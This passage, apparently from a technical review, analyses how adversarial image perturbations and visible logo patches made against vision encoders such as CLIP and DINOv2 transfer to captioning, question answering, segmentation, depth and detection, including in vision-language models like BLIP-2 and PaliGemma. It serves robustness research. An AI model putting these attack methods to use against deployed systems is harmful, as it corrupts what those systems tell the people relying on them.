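| Questions about numbers (accuracy) | SigLIP, in PaliGemma | 72.5 | 38.7 |
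| Other questions (accuracy) | SigLIP, in PaliGemma | 76.9 | 41.6 |

ViT-G has more than 50 times as many parameters as ViT-S, but its size gave it little protection. Even a typical pixel change of 1.4 out of 255, a PSNR of 45 decibels, lowered PaliGemma's CIDEr score to 33.0. The attacker didn't need the language model, just as in the encoder-only attacks on Show-and-Tell.

Question answering kept much more of its score than captioning, partly because a model can guess some answers from the question alone, whereas a captioning prompt gives no hint of the caption. Yes/no questions appear to hold up best, but guessing would get about half of them right. Yes/no accuracy kept 57% of its margin over chance, close to the 54% of original accuracy that "other" questions kept. A model can also guess some of those, such as the colour of a banana.

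Extra text can make up for some of the damage. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023), researchers asked language models that accept images to name the main object in an attacked photograph. Under PGD and a variant of it, the accuracy of two models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, dropped by an average of 60%. When the researchers added a short generated description of the correct object to the prompt, the drop was 20%. They suggest that the description may help the language model recover the object's attributes from the corrupted features. But the description is also a strong hint that would improve the answers of a model that received no usable image. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well the whole system works than of what the features contain.

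### The features that each task reads

A feature attack on one layer doesn't necessarily harm a head that uses another. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the CLS token at each of the 12 layers of DINOv2 ViT-S and measured the effect on the two PascalVOC heads, which both use the last layer. Attacking the last layer lowered classification accuracy to 7.5%, but a perturbation of the same overall strength aimed at layer 6 left it at 91.1%.

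The effect doesn't grow steadily with depth, since attacking the CLS token at layer 3 lowered accuracy to 27.1%. Attacks on the patch vectors follow a similar pattern, with the weakest results around layer 5. Pulfer and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it agrees with the local damage that Fort and Lakshminarayanan found when they attacked individual probes in a ResNet-152.

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari tested two attacks on CLIP's image-text matching, Co-Attack and SGA, which provide a useful comparison for captioning. Both are designed to break the match between a photograph and its caption, so they are the nearest equivalent of a label attack on zero-shot CLIP. The researchers also tested two feature attacks of their own. One pushes the encoder's output away from its clean value. The other disrupts the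 encoder's attention, the weights that determine how much information each patch takes from every other patch.

They computed all four attacks on a CLIP encoder with a budget of 8 and gave the resulting photographs to BLIP-2, which then wrote the captions. These are the CIDEr scores for two collections of photographs, with the share of the clean score in brackets:

| Attack | COCO | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|
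| None | 129.1 | 67.4 |
| Co-Attack (image-text matching) | 98.1 (76%) | 52.0 (77%) |
| SGA (image-text matching) | 88.1 (68%) | 41.8 (62%) |
| Encoder output | 19.4 (15%) | 13.6 (20%) |
| Attention | 7.9 (6%) | 3.5 (5%) |

The two matching attacks are effective at their own task. On a smaller CLIP encoder, with a budget of only 2 and no changes to the text, Co-Attack kept the right caption from ranking first for 94.9% of COCO photographs, and SGA did so for 97.3%. Yet with four times that budget, they left BLIP-2 with about two thirds or more of its captioning score. This resembles the contrast between PGD and FDA on Show-and-Tell, but BLIP-2 kept much more of its captioning score than Show-and-Tell did. One likely reason is that BLIP-2 doesn't depend on the vector that CLIP compares with text, whereas Show-and-Tell received only the pooled vector from which the class scores are computed.

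This is the best recent evidence for Ganeshan and colleagues' claim, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers ran their own attacks for 250 steps. If the older attacks ran for fewer, some of the gap comes from the extra steps rather than the objective. The paper also refers to two versions of BLIP-2, only one of which uses the CLIP encoder that the researchers attacked. If they tested the other version, the matching attacks may simply have transferred badly. This is unlikely, because the two feature attacks would also have had to transfer, and they did severe damage.

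Silva and colleagues also attacked segmentation and depth estimation models built on DINOv2 ViT-S, again with a budget of 8. For segmentation, attacking the encoder's output lowered mIoU from 0.420 to 0.026, while an attack designed for segmentation lowered it to 0.010, a relative efficiency of 96% on Pulfer and colleagues' scale. For depth estimation, attacking the encoder's output raised the root mean squared error from 0.49 to 1.44, while an attack designed for depth estimation raised it to 2.60, a relative efficiency of only 45%. Disrupting the attention instead raised the relative efficiency to 48%.

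A depth head doesn't have to identify objects, so it may use directions in the feature space that the feature attack changes less. The researchers argue that depth estimation is more sensitive to attention than to the overall embedding because it needs spatial detail. The results on the larger ViT-B support this, with an error of 1.35 for the attention attack and 1.07 for the attack on the encoder's output. However, segmentation also needs spatial detail, and the same attacks almost destroy its accuracy. Whether a task depends on recognizing objects therefore seems to matter more than whether it works pixel by pixel.

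Neither the depth test nor this segmentation test included an attack on class scores. If the explanation is right, a classification attack on DINOv2 should harm depth estimates much less than segmentation. This would be easy to check with Pulfer and colleagues' setup.

### Fine-tuned encoders

Pulfer and colleagues also ran gray-box tests, using two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, a popular and cheaper method, keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices:

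W′ = W + BA

In this experiment, LoRA applied rank-8 corrections to two of the matrices in each attention layer. For a 768 × 768 matrix, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2% as many.

The researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 and two other encoders, MAE and MSN, to classify ImageNet photographs. They then attacked the original public encoders and tested the attacked images on the fine-tuned ones. The table shows accuracy on ten easily distinguished classes:

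| Attack on the public encoder | Encoder | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | DINOv2 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Classification | MAE | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| Classification | MSN | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |
| Features | DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Features | MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| Features | MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gives almost no protection, while full fine-tuning restores most of the accuracy. The remaining loss is hard to judge because Pulfer and colleagues don't report clean accuracies for the fine-tuned models. Without fine-tuning, the clean accuracies were 90.5% for DINOv2, 71.5% for MAE and 85.8% for MSN.

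Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights enough that a perturbation computed for the old weights no longer points in a harmful direction, but it doesn't make the encoder more stable in general. An attacker with the new weights could compute a new perturbation, and nothing in this experiment suggests that it would fail.

Full fine-tuning does not always block an attack on the public encoder either. In the gray-box test on Show-and-Tell, whose encoder was also fine-tuned, FDA reduced caption quality almost to the level of white noise. FDA disrupts every layer, and with a budget of 8 it probably changed the photographs more than Pulfer and colleagues' attacks did. Either difference could explain why it transferred so well.

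The effects of an attack can spread very little between models when one has been fine-tuned for a new task, as an object detector built from CLIP shows. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP's caption search with DenseCLIP, a detector that starts from CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder and fine-tunes it. They used PGD with a budget of 8 and measured how well the detector locates and names objects using mAP.

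| Attack | Caption search (Recall@1) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.24 | 24.0 |
| On CLIP | 0.1 | 20.3 |
| On the detector | 42.08 | 0.0 |
| On both at once | 39.1 | 0.0 |
| On the detector, then on CLIP | 0.24 | 5.1 |

The attack on CLIP almost eliminated correct results in caption search but left the detector with 85% of its score. In Pulfer and colleagues' test on a frozen encoder, the classification attack left segmentation with 24% of its score. The detector also needs class information to name objects, so that need can't explain why it did better. Fine-tuning is the obvious difference, but the detector also uses a grid of features from before CLIP combines them into one vector.

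The joint attack failed on caption search even though it had full access to both models, so poor transfer can't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of the two objectives often point in different directions and that the detector's gradients dominate. When they allotted a budget of 6 to attacking the detector and then 2 to attacking CLIP, one perturbation damaged both tasks. They report the detector's loss under this attack as 78.8% in one place and 89.8% in another. The two tasks are therefore vulnerable in different directions, but one small perturbation can combine both.

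They also state that attacks on detailed tasks such as detection often transfer better than attacks on broader ones. Their plain PGD results show the reverse. Attacking the detector lowered the caption search score by 9%, while attacking CLIP lowered the detector's score by about 16%.

### One pattern for every image

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that has to work on every photograph, so it can't be tailored to any one of them. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, learned such patterns on CIP by disrupting image-text matching, with a perturbation budget of 12. They tested the patterns on BLIP, a separate model fine-tuned for captioning. The most effective of six attack methods lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 131.38 to 106.60, and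 the least effective lowered it only to 127.14.

They attribute the weak effect to the difference between the tasks, because matching depends on the overall similarity of image and text, while captioning needs fine details. But the attack also had to transfer from CLIP to BLIP, and it transfers badly even when the task stays the same. Used alone, the image pattern from their method disrupted caption search for 20% of photographs on the model ALBEF and 24% on the model TCL. Most of the captioning score may therefore have survived because the encoder was different.

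A comparison within ALBEF removes some of this difficulty. One of the image-only patterns, learned on ALBEF itself, disrupted its caption search for 83% of photographs. On the version of ALBEF built for visual grounding, which finds the part of an image that a phrase describes, the same method lowered accuracy only from 51.2% to 45.5%. Other methods lowered it to as low as 31.6%, but they also replaced a word in the phrase, so changes to the image features can't account for all of that loss.

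The two versions of ALBEF have different weights, and the researchers didn't test grounding with the original encoder frozen. As with the CLIP detector, the result shows that a successful attack on matching can leave a related model largely usable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of fine-tuning.

### Visible patches

An attack can also place a visible object in the picture. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) recoloured and positioned familiar logos to make zero-shot CLIP assign the photograph a chosen class. They kept each logo's outline so that people would still recognize it. They worked with pairs of ordinary and infrared images. They then reused the altered images, without further changes, on six language models that accept images.

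Another language model graded the captions from 0 to 100. For the ordinary photographs, the six models' average grades were between 74 and 85 without a logo, and the optimized logos lowered them by an average of 11.3 points. A patch with random settings lowered them by 6.7 points, so more than half of the damage could come from covering part of the scene with a distracting object. In question answering, the logos lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the random patch by 1.9.

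Four of the six models use the CLIP encoder that the researchers attacked, and the other two use a different one. If the attack corrupted features specific to that encoder, the four should suffer more. They did on captioning, where their scores fell an average of 5.9 points more under the attack than under the random patch, compared with 2.0 points for the other two. On question answering the order was reversed, with extra drops of 2.2 percentage points for the four and 3.6 for the other two. A visible logo may affect many encoders in similar ways because its colours and shapes resemble something else, which is not true of faint noise.

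For ordinary photographs, the language models described the chosen class as a real part of the scene in 30% of captions and 23% of answers to questions about objects. For infrared images, the figures were 41% and 47%. The figures for photographs are similar to the 22% to 35% that Chen and colleagues found for Show-and-Tell using invisible perturbations, although the two studies counted successes differently. In both studies, attacks on a classifier controlled the predicted class far more reliably than they controlled what the language model wrote.

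### Replacing an object in every task

Attacks spread most consistently across tasks when they target what the tasks have in common. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked Florence-2, a model that handles many vision tasks with one set of weights. They changed only the region around one object. Their attack averages the features of the patches in that region, then pushes the average toward the text embedding of a new class and away from embeddings close to that of the original class. It combines feature attacks and class attacks by moving features toward a target class.

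Each attacked image was tested on four tasks: captioning, object detection, region classification and object localization. An attack counted as successful if the model treated the original object as a member of the new class.

| Attack | Captioning | Detection | Region class | Location | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the whole image | 62.5% | 34.3% | 77.6% | 43.1% | 24.6% |
| PGD on the object's region | 60.1% | 49.3% | 72.0% | 49.3% | 31.1% |
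| Full method | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |

The full method succeeds on all four tasks for almost twice as many images as it would if success on each task were independent. Independence would give about 23%, the product of the four separate rates. The tasks therefore tend to fail together, as would happen if they all used the same altered representation of the object. Some photographs may also be easier to attack than others, which would have the same effect.

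Restricting PGD to the object's region made it slightly less successful at changing captions and region classes, but more successful on all four tasks together. An attack that can change the whole image may alter the background in ways that mislead the captioner without changing how the model detects the object. Lin and colleagues also attacked the tasks one at a time, using each task's training loss. These attacks worked well on the chosen task but succeeded much less often on all four together.

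The budget was 32, four times that of most feature experiments, so the perturbations are easier to notice. All four tasks also depend on the object's class, so the results provide little evidence about information that doesn't depend on class, such as the object's distance or the position of its edges.
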